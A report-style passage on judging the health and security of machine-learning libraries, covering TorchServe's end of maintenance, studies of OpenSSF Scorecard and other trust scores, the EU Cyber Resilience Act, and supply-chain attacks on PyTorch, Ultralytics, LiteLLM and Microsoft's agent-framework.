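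Users had at least five months between the notice and the archiving, but no promise of security fixes in that time. The lack of a promise matters more for TorchServe than for a library that runs only on a researcher's laptop, because outsiders may be able to send requests to the server.

The usual check for recent activity would not have revealed the problem. According to ecosyste.ms, someone pushed a change to the repository on 6 August, the day before it closed and five months after its maintainers announced that they were no longer actively maintaining it. A developer who looked only at that date would have thought the project was healthy. The repository also had more than 4,300 stars.

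Maintenance of TorchServe ended even though PyTorch, its main framework, was famous and had belonged to a foundation since 2022. Before adopting a companion library, a developer should look for a commitment to provide security fixes for that specific library for a stated period.

### Why packages leave a framework

A framework can also lose the packages built on it while its backer remains fully committed. Gao and colleagues found that 364 packages had dropped TensorFlow by November 2021, about 14% of all those that had ever depended on it. For PyTorch the number was 201, or about 6%. The researchers could find explanations for 83 of the TensorFlow packages and 44 of the PyTorch ones. Some gave more than one reason:

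| Reason for leaving | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with other software or hardware | 23 (28%) | 10 (23%) |
| Better performance without it | 16 (19%) | 7 (16%) |
| Framework unused, or assumed to be installed already | 15 (18%) | 4 (9%) |
| Letting users choose which build to install | 15 (18%) | 1 (2%) |
| Smaller installation | 10 (12%) | 13 (30%) |
| Simpler functions | 9 (11%) | 13 (30%) |
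| Support for more than one framework | 3 (4%) | 5 (11%) |

The differences largely reflect how each framework's owners chose to distribute it. PyTorch came as one package, which avoided the conflicts among TensorFlow's separate packages but made the download huge. Developers who built packages on the frameworks could not change either decision, so some dropped the framework as a dependency.

Some did this by making the deep-learning features optional, so that only people who wanted them had to install the framework. Others moved those features into a separate package, or ran their models with ONNX Runtime, a smaller program that works with models from different frameworks.

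No package on the list dropped the framework because its developers worried about who controlled it. But a package that makes the framework optional, or works with more than one, also gives its users some protection if a company stops supporting its framework. A dropped dependency on PyTorch may therefore be a good sign to a developer comparing libraries. The data cover only packages whose developers gave a reason for leaving, and they are five years old, so the percentages may have changed.

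### What changed when PyTorch moved to a foundation

In September 2022, Meta gave PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the foundation separates business decisions from technical ones. Meta shared the first governing board with three chip makers (Nvidia, Intel and AMD), three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services), IBM and Hugging Face. The foundation manages the website, the GitHub repository and the social media accounts, and pays for hosting and events. PyTorch kept its existing structure for technical decisions.

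Under this arrangement, Meta can no longer decide alone what happens to the project's name, website or repository. But it can still reassign its engineers, and the foundation's budget for hosting and events would not pay for replacements.

In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) measured how the move affected contributions. They followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and compared groups before and after the announcement, which surprised outsiders. Participation by other companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, while Meta's fell. The total number of contributors grew only slightly.

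Nearly all the extra participation came from chip makers. Yue and Nagle attribute this to the code a chip maker has to write specifically for PyTorch before its chips work well with it. While Meta controlled PyTorch, it could later have made decisions that wasted this investment. App developers and cloud providers faced less of this risk, and their participation did not change.

This is encouraging for someone who wants to run PyTorch on AMD or Intel chips, but the effect on the framework as a whole was modest. The outside companies in the study made only 7% of commits, so even a 25% increase in their commits would add less than 2% to the total. Meta made over 70% of commits during the period. The study measured participation, so it cannot show whether users got fixes sooner. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, though according to the paper the foundation had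 no role in the analysis.

### Do institutions and funding keep projects alive?

Malviya Thakur and colleagues conducted the largest study of institutional backing, covering 18,247 scientific projects. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare the risk of abandonment at any given age between projects with some feature and otherwise similar projects without it. A ratio below 1 means the projects with the feature have a lower risk.

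A hazard ratio is easier to picture as a share of surviving projects. If S is the share of projects without the feature that are still active at a certain age, and HR is the hazard ratio, then the share with the feature is:

S with the feature = (S without it)^HR

Suppose that half of the projects without the feature are still active. The study's ratios then give:

| Feature | Hazard ratio | Still active, compared with 50% |
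|---|---|---|
| A core author with a government email address | 0.86 | 0.5^0.86 ≈ 55% |
| README mentions a paper or funding | 0.90 | 0.5^0.90 ≈ 54% |
| A core author with a university email address | 1.08 | 0.5^1.08 ≈ 47% |

These differences are small. Government laboratories may offer steadier jobs, while students and postdoctoral researchers usually move on after a few years. Software with a larger core team, or with more projects depending on it, also tended to have a lower risk.

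The measures are rough. The researchers identified institutions by email addresses ending in ".gov" or ".edu", which are mostly American, so a project at a European university could count as having no academics. They also combined papers and funding into one measure, which makes it impossible to tell how much funding alone helps. A language model decided which READMEs mentioned either one, and in a test it correctly recognised only 48% of those that mentioned neither.

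The study didn't measure company backing, so readers can't use its figures to estimate whether a company's machine-learning library will last longer than a volunteer's. The number of people who can fix and release the library and its owners' written promises are more useful signals than the type of owner.

### What European law asks of backers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for software and devices sold in the EU. It also creates duties for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use and help keep it viable. The PyTorch Foundation appears to be a steward. A volunteer who maintains a library alone is not, because a steward must be a legal entity such as a foundation or company.

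A steward must write down and follow a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities and encourages people to report them. It must cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy on request. If it helps develop the software, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the article on stewards applies from 11 December 2027. From that date, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written, which could help libraries with few developers.

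The Act doesn't require a steward to keep a library going or to fix a flaw by a deadline. A steward could still end a project the way TorchServe ended, with a notice that no more security patches are planned.

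## Do combined security scores predict fewer vulnerabilities?

Checking a library's commits, issue tracker, advisories and owners can take hours, so several tools combine such signals into a single score. The best known is Scorecard, a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group hosted by the Linux Foundation. Two studies tested whether packages with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities. The first found that they had more, while the second found fewer, partly because the studies counted different things. Neither study shows that a high score predicts fewer vulnerabilities in the future.

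### How Scorecard calculates a score

Scorecard automatically examines a project's repository and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 checks. OpenSSF weights each check by how serious it considers a failure: 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

| Check | Weight | What earns a good mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | No automation that an outsider could hijack |
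| Binary-Artifacts | 7.5 | No compiled programs among the source files |
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | Settings that block unreviewed or destructive changes |
| Code-Review | 7.5 | A second person approves recent changes |
| Dependency-Update-Tool | 7.5 | A bot that proposes dependency updates |
| Maintained | 7.5 | Commits and issue activity in the last 90 days |
| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | Cryptographic signatures on releases |
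| Token-Permissions | 7.5 | Read-only access for automation by default |
| Vulnerabilities | 7.5 | No known, unfixed vulnerabilities |
| Fuzzing | 5 | Use of a fuzzer |
| Packaging | 5 | Automated publishing of packages |
| Pinned-Dependencies | 5 | Exact versions in build scripts and workflows |
| SAST | 5 | Tools that search code for flaws without running it |
| Security-Policy | 5 | A published security policy |
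| CI-Tests | 2.5 | Automatic tests before maintainers merge a change |
| CII-Best-Practices | 2.5 | OpenSSF's own best-practices badge |
| Contributors | 2.5 | Recent contributors from several organisations |
| License | 2.5 | A published licence |

The overall score is a weighted average:

Score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose only three checks apply to a library, which gets 10 on Maintained, 0 on Fuzzing and 10 on License:

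(7.5 × 10 + 5 × 0 + 2.5 × 10) ÷ (7.5 + 5 + 2.5) = 100 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.7

A library with 0 on Maintained and 10 on the other two would score 75 ÷ 15 = 5.0, because Maintained has the largest weight of the three. These weights are OpenSSF's judgement, and other tools use different ones. Hipcheck, a similar tool from the research organisation MITRE, gives every analysis equal weight by default. With equal weights, both libraries would score 6.7.

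When Scorecard can't find clear evidence either way, or runs into an error, it records −1 for the check and leaves the check out of the average. It records 0 when it determines that the practice is absent. A library can therefore score higher with a −1 than with a 0. If the first library had −1 on Fuzzing instead of 0, its score would be 100 ÷ 10 = 10.

The scoring rules also change over time. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) reported that even empty repositories scored 10 on Dangerous-Workflow, because they had no automation that could be dangerous. By the time of *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), such repositories scored −1. Scores from 2022 are therefore not directly comparable with current ones.

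### What the checks can and cannot detect

The Maintained check covers only the last 90 days. An archived repository gets 0, and so does one less than 90 days old, because it is too new to judge. For the rest, Scorecard counts commits and the maintainers' activity on issues. OpenSSF's documentation sets one commit a week as the standard for full marks, and published results fit this formula:

Mark = 10 × (commits + issue updates) ÷ 12, rounded down, up to a maximum of 10

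A project with two commits and no issue updates gets a maintenance score of 1.7, which rounds down to 1, while a project with twelve commits that each correct a typo gets 10. A finished library with no activity for six months gets 0, although it would easily pass MITRE's equivalent test, which by default allows 71 weeks between commits. OpenSSF acknowledges in its documentation that some small libraries need no maintenance, and it treats a low score as a reason to investigate further.

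The check would also have given little warning about the end of TorchServe, because Scorecard doesn't use maintainers' announcements. Only the archiving of the repository months later would have guaranteed a score of 0. Because the score describes the past, *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard for GitHub Repositories* (2026) predicts a PyPI library's future score from its commits, issues and other project data.

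The Code-Review check covers roughly the last 30 commits. One unreviewed change by a person lowers the score from 10 to 3, and a second lowers it to 0. Reviews by AI don't count, because OpenSSF wants a second person to understand the change. A library with one maintainer will therefore usually score 0, however careful that person is.

Most Scorecard checks examine the GitHub repository rather than the package that pip installs. Binary-Artifacts would miss the vulnerable copy of libxml2 inside the igraph package, because igraph's build process adds it later. Signed-Releases looks for signature files on GitHub, but most Python projects publish on PyPI. In 2022, 93% of PyPI packages got −1 on that check. In May 2024, the Fuzzing check could recognise a project's own fuzz tests in Go, Haskell, JavaScript and TypeScript, but not in Python or C++. A machine-learning library could still pass by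 using one of two fuzzing services that Scorecard detects.

Some marks are easy to earn. OpenSSF scans a million important projects every week and publishes the results, but it leaves out CI-Tests, Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool because they need too many requests to GitHub. The other 15 checks have a total weight of 92.5. If all 15 apply, an owner who adds a security policy and makes twelve trivial commits could raise the public score by:

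(5 × 10 + 7.5 × 10) ÷ 92.5 ≈ 1.4 points

OpenSSF warns that the overall score does not show what a project does, because many combinations of marks produce the same number. It recommends using the detailed results instead. A company can write its own rules, such as "reject archived repositories", and have a program apply them to Scorecard's output (OpenSSF, 2024). This keeps a good licence file from partly making up for an unfixed vulnerability, as it can in an average.

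### Higher scores, more reported vulnerabilities

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared Scorecard results with vulnerability records for 1,833 npm packages and 589 PyPI packages. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more, and the average package had about 2.4. The link was weak, with the score explaining only 4% of the variation between packages.

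The researchers' main explanation is popularity. On average, each package had 72 million downloads in a year and 427 other packages that depended directly on it. Popular packages attract more scrutiny, but the researchers did not adjust for popularity, so they could not confirm that it caused the result.

The study also included only packages with at least one reported flaw, because it selected them from vulnerability databases. It therefore cannot show whether high-scoring packages are more likely to avoid reported flaws altogether.

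Timing is also a problem, because the researchers counted every vulnerability reported over a package's lifetime but used scores only from 2022. Suppose a project had ten serious flaws in 2019, then introduced code review and a security policy. The data would show a good score and a bad record, even if the new practices had prevented every flaw since.

The same study tested individual practices with four statistical models. The three better models explained 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and the fourth did slightly worse than always guessing the average. The researchers still concluded that Maintained, Code Review, Branch Protection and Security Policy would improve a package's security. The models don't support this, because they rank a practice by how much it helps to predict the count, regardless of whether it goes with more vulnerabilities or fewer.

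### Fewer open vulnerabilities among 146,951 packages

Zahan and Williams tried to fix these problems with a much larger sample. They started from 2.1 million npm packages and kept those with a GitHub repository, at least one dependency and at least one dependent. They also dropped repositories that contained several packages, because packages in the same repository would have shared a score. This left 146,951 packages with a Scorecard result.

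They measured three outcomes:

- **Open vulnerabilities:** the number of known, unfixed flaws in the repository and its dependencies.
- **Update time:** how long, on average, the package keeps using an outdated direct dependency after a newer version appears.
- **Repair time:** how long, on average, it keeps using a vulnerable direct dependency after a fixed version appears.

The median package had one open vulnerability, but the mean was 16.4 because some had hundreds. The median update time was 222 days and the median repair time was 940 days. Repair times were available for only about 22,000 packages, or 15%, because many packages had no dependency with a reported flaw and an available fix.

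The researchers first used regression to estimate how each outcome changes with the score, adjusting for the number of contributors, downloads and direct dependencies, and for the repository's age and size.

They then matched repositories, using the same five factors to estimate each one's chance of scoring above the median. For example, if a repository had a 60% chance and did score above the median, they paired it with one that had almost the same chance but scored below, then compared the outcomes. This makes the two groups similar on the five factors, but it doesn't account for anything the researchers didn't measure, such as a company's security budget.

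| Outcome | Regression coefficient | Effect of one extra point | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vulnerabilities | −1.4 | × 0.25 | −1.9 |
| Update time | −0.2 | × 0.82 | −0.5 |
| Repair time | −0.1 | × 0.90 | +74.7 |

The third column follows from the type of regression. Zahan and Williams used models with a log link, which predict the logarithm of the outcome:

log(expected outcome) = constant + coefficient × score + effects of the other factors

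Adding one point to the score therefore multiplies the expected outcome by e raised to the power of the coefficient. For open vulnerabilities, e^−1.4 ≈ 0.25, so each extra point goes with about a quarter as many. The paper describes this as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, which is a mistake. For a package with 20 expected vulnerabilities, one extra point would mean about 5, not 18.6. (The model also treats some packages separately as certain to have none, and the factor of 0.25 applies to the rest.)

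The two methods give opposite results for repair time. Higher scores were associated with faster repairs in the regression, but after matching, high-scoring packages were slower to replace vulnerable dependencies. When the researchers split the packages into groups, higher scores were associated with faster repairs in newer repositories and in those with more code, contributors, dependencies or downloads. Higher scores were associated with slower repairs in older, smaller and less popular repositories. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may create extra work that small projects struggle to handle.

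The size of the matched differences is hard to judge because the paper gives no units. It lists open vulnerabilities and update time among the log-transformed measures, but not repair time, so the +74.7 for repair time is probably in days, which would be about 8% of the median. The −0.5 for update time would be trivial if it is also in days, but if it is a logarithm, updates took about 40% less time, which would be a substantial improvement.

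### Does the score partly predict itself?

The result for open vulnerabilities has a more serious problem, because the overall score may include the vulnerability count it was used to predict. Zahan and Williams took that count from Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check, which is also part of the overall score. The check gives 10 for no open flaws, 9 for one, and so on down to 0 for ten or more. They removed it when they tested practices individually, but they describe the overall score as an average of all 18 checks and don't mention removing it there.

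A high score would then go with fewer open vulnerabilities even if none of the other practices made any difference. To see how much this could matter, take a typical repository in the sample. It has no automated workflows, which makes three checks inconclusive, and gets −1 on Signed-Releases and Packaging. The public scan leaves out another three checks. The ten that remain have a total weight of 57.5. If this repository goes from no open vulnerabilities to ten, its score changes by:

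7.5 × 10 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 1.3 points

About 90% of the repositories scored 3.6 or lower, so 1.3 points is more than a third of the range most of them fall in. This may help explain why the estimated effect is so large. By that estimate, three extra points would cut the expected number of vulnerabilities by more than 98%, far more than better habits are likely to achieve.

The researchers could settle this by recalculating the score without the Vulnerabilities check and rerunning the analysis. Their result for update time is more convincing because no check in the score measures update time directly. However, projects that update their dependencies quickly also tend to have fewer open vulnerabilities.

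The matched comparison divides packages at the median, and because most packages score low, it mostly compares very low scores with only slightly higher ones. It gives little guidance to a developer choosing between a library that scores 5 and one that scores 8.

The scores and the vulnerabilities also date from about the same time, so the study can't show that good practices came first. A better test would take scores from a past date, using OpenSSF's public data, and track vulnerabilities in the same packages over the next two or three years.

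### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The 2022 study counted flaws that people had ever reported in the package itself, and none of them was still open. The 2025 study counted only open flaws and included those in dependencies. Consider two invented packages:

| | Past flaws, all fixed | Open flaws in its own code | Open flaws in dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 12 | 0 | 0 |
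| Maple | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Cedar looks 12 times worse by the 2022 measure, while Maple looks far worse by the 2025 measure. Both results could occur if Cedar's maintainers invite vulnerability reports, fix what people find and keep their dependencies current, while Maple's have done nothing for years.

A count of open flaws is more relevant to somebody choosing a library than a lifetime total, but it can include flaws that never reach the library's users. Some of the dependencies in a repository may be tools that only the library's developers use, and pip may install newer versions of the others than the repository lists.

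### Which practices mattered most?

Zahan and Williams also tested 12 practices individually with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The practices explained 38% of the variation in open vulnerabilities, about 42% in repair time and 20% in update time. Code Review, Maintained, Pinned Dependencies and Branch Protection ranked near the top for all three. The researchers then used matching to find the direction of each link:

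| Practice | Open vulnerabilities | Update time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review | More | Longer | Longer |
| Maintained | Fewer | Shorter | Longer |
| Pinned Dependencies | Fewer | Shorter | Longer |
| Branch Protection | Fewer | Longer | Longer |

Packages with code review did worse on all three outcomes. The researchers suggest that review helps people discover more vulnerabilities. That could be true of a package's own code, but the count also includes flaws in dependencies, which a package's reviewers would rarely discover. It also doesn't explain the slower updates, which may simply have to wait for a second person's approval. Larger projects are also more likely to review code, and matching may not have removed every difference between large and small projects.

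Having a licence was among the five most important practices for predicting open vulnerabilities, and was associated with fewer of them. A licence can't prevent a flaw, so, like a provenance record, it is probably a sign of careful maintainers. The same may be true of some practices that sound more relevant to security.

### An index that ten developers weighted

Albrecht and Reitmann took a different approach to the weights in their Dependency Confidence Index, published in August 2026. They asked ten developers to compare nine factors in pairs and say which mattered more. From the answers they calculated a weight for each factor:

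| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Security | 0.277 |
| Source code quality | 0.164 |
| Project health | 0.140 |
| Dependency management | 0.096 |
| Documentation | 0.092 |
| Development process | 0.073 |
| Licence | 0.072 |
| Release cadence | 0.049 |
| Reputation | 0.037 |

All ten respondents were men aged 25 to 40, and Albrecht and Reitmann treat the weights as provisional. Like other surveys of what developers value, this one shows what people consider important, not what predicts safe software.

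The researchers tried the index on the 100 PyPI packages with the most dependents and got results for 92. Security had the largest weight but didn't affect the ranking, because every package got the maximum security score. The researchers attribute this to their choice of popular, current packages, none of which had a known vulnerability.

Even with known vulnerabilities, security would barely have affected the index. One of its two security measures divides the number of vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code by 27 and subtracts the result from 1. A library with 100,000 lines and 27 open vulnerabilities has 0.27 per 1,000 lines, so it gets:

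1 − 0.27 ÷ 27 = 0.99

This measure makes up half of the security factor, so the 27 vulnerabilities would lower the whole index by only about 0.001 on its scale from 0 to 1. Whether the project uses a recognised tool to manage its dependencies changes the index by 0.096, because that factor is all or nothing. This is more than the standard deviation of the packages' scores (0.087). A factor's influence on the index depends on how much its measurements vary as well as on its weight.

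The index also treats some missing data as failure. The researchers' software couldn't measure how much of each package's code its tests cover, so it recorded 0 for every package. Scorecard handles missing data better by marking it −1, though it then ignores whatever couldn't be measured.

For the 85 packages with both scores, the correlation between the index and Scorecard was 0.396. Some of this correlation arises because both scores use the same information about licences, automated testing and dependency tools. When Albrecht and Reitmann removed these measures and weighted the rest equally, the correlation fell to 0.228, which means that either score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

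They nevertheless interpret the correlation as evidence that the index is valid, though they are more cautious when they discuss its limits. Even perfect agreement would not show that either score predicts safety, because both might reflect how large or well organised a project is. To test either score, researchers need to compare it with later outcomes, such as serious flaws or slow fixes.

To support using Scorecard as the standard, Albrecht and Reitmann cite a finding that it can identify vulnerable projects with 78% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if 78% of the projects in a test had no known vulnerabilities, a program that labelled every project as safe would be just as accurate.

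### Does common advice add anything to a project's size?

In *(Nothing But) Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow*, Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2023) tested whether the signals commonly recommended for choosing npm packages are more informative than a project's size. They took the signals from five articles by developers and from US government guidelines, then measured them in 7,162 packages with more than 100,000 downloads a week. Several of the measurements came from Scorecard.

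The researchers measured two outcomes other than vulnerabilities. The first was the share of commits whose message contains the word "bug" or "bugs", a rough measure of how much work goes into fixing bugs. The second was the number of GitHub issues divided by weekly downloads. The researchers calculated the correlation between each recommendation and each outcome, then adjusted for the numbers of contributors and forks.

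| Recommendation | Share of bug commits | After adjusting | Issues per download | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many stars | 0.436 | −0.007 | 0.705 | 0.100 |
| Code-review policy | 0.235 | −0.020 | 0.356 | 0.047 |
| Dependency-update tool | 0.215 | −0.007 | 0.373 | 0.151 |
| Static analysis tool | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.132 | 0.021 |
| Security policy | 0.096 | 0.001 | 0.058 | −0.108 |

Nearly all the apparent value of these signals disappears after the adjustment. A package with a code-review policy has a higher share of bug-fixing commits mainly because it tends to have more people working on it. Wyss and colleagues conclude that developers should look at how many people examine and work on the code.

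The outcome measures weaken that conclusion. More issues per download could mean that users look closely at a package, that it has many bugs, or that people ask a lot of questions about it, so a developer can't use this number to tell which package is better. Downloads had the strongest link with it after the adjustment (−0.773), partly because the researchers divided by downloads. A project also appears to fix no bugs if its developers write "fix crash" instead of "fix bug" in their commit messages.

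The study also had little chance of detecting the effect of rare practices such as fuzzing, because fewer than one package in a thousand used a fuzzer that the researchers could recognise. Its results are therefore consistent with fuzzers having found many flaws in TensorFlow and PyTorch.

### What this means for machine-learning libraries

None of these studies reports separate results for machine-learning libraries. The closest match is Albrecht and Reitmann's sample of popular PyPI packages, which included NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers. The average Scorecard result in that sample was 6.2, while about 90% of the npm repositories scored 3.6 or lower. The main evidence that higher scores go with fewer open vulnerabilities therefore comes from packages unlike the libraries most machine-learning developers would consider.

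The Vulnerabilities check covers only published flaws, so PyTorch's score on it would have been too high in the years when few of its flaws had CVEs. None of Scorecard's 18 checks covers wrong numerical results or support for particular graphics chips, so a library could get 10 on every check and still train a model incorrectly on the team's hardware. The checks also don't test whether a library loads model files safely. PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which is meant to ensure this, had two serious flaws in about a year.

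Individual results can still help. For a machine-learning library with a lot of native code, the Fuzzing check is useful because many known flaws in such code involve unusual inputs, which fuzzers are good at producing. A score of 10 shows only that the project uses a fuzzer, so the developer still needs to check whether it covers the C++ code and whether the maintainers fix what it finds. A score of 0 on Code-Review may only mean that the library has one maintainer. Relying on one person is also a risk, but a different one from careless reviewing, and the overall score doesn't separate the two.

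## Would the usual signals have warned of malicious releases?

Most trust signals describe a project over months or years, but a malicious release can appear on PyPI and disappear within an hour. Five attacks between December 2022 and November 2026 reached users of four well-known AI projects. In two of them, a careful developer could have found a public warning sign the day before. Checking the individual release, especially its age, would have protected users better than checking the project.

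### Five attacks on AI software

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. Companies can run it as a shared server that stores their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so one infected server can expose all those accounts (*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, 2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they had exploited the security scanner Trivy to get a publishing token, a kind of password that lets a program upload packages. The same group had already put malware into Trivy's official releases (Poireault, *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

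People noticed the malware because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash computers, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the package was malicious, as Willison (2026) recounts in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. PyPI received the first of 13 reports 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the versions 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload.

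PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 over 46 minutes (Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*). The rates are similar, at roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute. The totals differ mainly because PyPI and Hnyk used different figures for how long the versions were available, and PyPI is better placed to know. Neither total measures how many organisations lost keys.

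LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their release process, but attackers got in again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a key that the team had accidentally made public in May. The team removed the file containing it but never cancelled the key. The attackers used it to reach an account with full control of LiteLLM's repositories, and from there two engineers' accounts. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed this rule that week to publish more often. The attackers started the release with one stolen account and approved it with another.

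Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes on 21 October. The team learned of it after about 80 minutes, though Wang doesn't say who noticed first. Infected Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the whole program) stayed online for almost another hour. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

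The attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, also went through the project's own release system. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers published four versions that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. They first took over the automated workflow that published releases, then used a PyPI token (PyPI, *Supply-chain attack analysis*, 2024). The malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, 2024).

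Users noticed this attack too. One saw that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported 100% processor use (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). The number of victims is unclear.

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, that stole passwords and keys. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers gained access. They uploaded the versions 33 minutes apart, and both were gone about 55 minutes after the first upload, according to the timeline in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026). The second appeared after someone had replaced the first with a clean version, so the clean-up had not removed the attackers' ability to publish (KBY Technologies, *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, 2026). Security companies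 were analysing the package within that hour, but it isn't clear who raised the alarm.

The harm was probably much smaller than in the LiteLLM attacks. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, which averages around 220 in 55 minutes. The stolen data went to a free web service that captured at most 50 messages, though each could contain several working keys. Microsoft took the repository offline as a precaution, and on 1 December there was still no date for its return (Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026)). Microsoft's repositories for ONNX Runtime, which some packages adopted in place of a full framework, disappeared the same evening. KIberblick's *ONNX Runtime ist von GitHub verschwunden* (2026) found no evidence for any explanation.

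The attacker in the PyTorch case uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, which didn't require access to any PyTorch account. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) needed a package of the same name that PyTorch distributed from its own server, but pip installed the malicious one because PyPI took precedence (Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year*). The attack affected people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022, according to PyTorch (2022).

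The PyTorch team learned of the package on 30 December, after it had been available for up to five days. The malware collected system information and files. Its creator claimed that they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data (Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022)), but outsiders can't easily check either claim.

### What a careful developer would have seen the day before

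| Library and date | Activity | Responsiveness | Vulnerability record | Popularity | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 24 December 2022 | New build every day | Mean first reply 16.5 days (2018–2023) | One CVE | One of the two main frameworks | Foundation, with most work by Meta |
| Ultralytics, 3 December 2024 | Probably frequent releases | Unclear | Known flaw in its automation | About 30,000 stars | Company |
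| LiteLLM, 23 March 2026 | Probably frequent releases | Unclear | Unclear | 15–20 million downloads a week | Company |
| LiteLLM, 20 October 2026 | New version about every 8 days | Rebuilt its release process after March | Advisory about the March attack | Probably similar to March | Company with a security director |
| agent-framework, 16 November 2026 | Release four days earlier | Cannot be checked while the repository is offline | Unclear | 41,000 downloads a week | Microsoft |

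There is enough data on activity, popularity and backing to conclude that these signals gave no warning, but too little to judge responsiveness. PyTorch's slow average reply was unrelated to the attack, and no comparable figures are available for the other libraries. The figure for LiteLLM's releases is an estimate from its version numbers, which went from 1.82 to 1.107 in about 211 days.

The clearest warning concerned Ultralytics. The attackers exploited a known flaw in its GitHub automation, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). A developer who only looked up vulnerabilities in the library's own code could easily have missed it. Scorecard's Dangerous-Workflow check looks for such flaws, but it isn't clear what score Ultralytics would have received.

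LiteLLM's March advisory was easier to find but harder to interpret. It showed that attackers considered the project worth attacking and had already stolen one of its tokens. But the developers had responded by strengthening their release process, so one could reasonably have concluded that LiteLLM was safer than before. The key that made the October attack possible had been public in May, but in a different repository, where nobody choosing a library would have thought to look.

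The usual signals do help against a more common kind of attack. According to PyPI, most malware arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble those of popular ones. A developer who insists on a long history and many real users will avoid most of these, as well as the repositories that use fake stars to spread malware. But these checks can't reveal that an attacker has just taken over a genuine library.

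### Why attackers choose healthy projects

The qualities that attract developers to a library also attract attackers. Users install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute and agent-framework about four times, so a malicious release of LiteLLM would reach far more machines before anyone reacted. Poireault describes how the group behind the March attack had moved from using lookalike package names to targeting trusted packages with real users.

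Frequent releases can also help an attacker. When a new version arrives every eight days, an extra one looks normal, and many projects install it automatically. LiteLLM's team had also relaxed its approval rule so that it could release more often, although Wang notes that the attackers had enough access to remove the rule themselves.

A well-known backer can make users' keys more valuable to attackers. The agent-framework malware concentrated on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which many users of a Microsoft toolkit probably use. PyPI warns that attackers also use tokens stolen from developers' machines to infect other packages, through which they steal more tokens.

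Popularity also has an advantage, because more users can notice a problem, but these cases don't show that it leads to quicker detection. LiteLLM's users sent PyPI 13 reports within a few hours in March, yet the agent-framework versions were removed faster despite far fewer downloads.

They also can't show how often attackers hijack a library, or whether popular ones are really at greater risk. The known cases are those that somebody detected and reported, and an attack on an obscure library may never make the news. Suppose there are 1,000 popular libraries and 100,000 obscure ones, and the public hears of four hijacked popular libraries and one obscure one. Two very different situations could produce that list:

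| | Popular libraries | Obscure libraries, first situation | Obscure libraries, second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of libraries | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actually hijacked | 4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Known to the public | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| True rate | 0.4% | 0.01% | 1% |

A popular library is 40 times as likely to be hijacked as an obscure one in the first situation, and less than half as likely in the second. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to search equally hard for malware in random samples of popular and obscure libraries.

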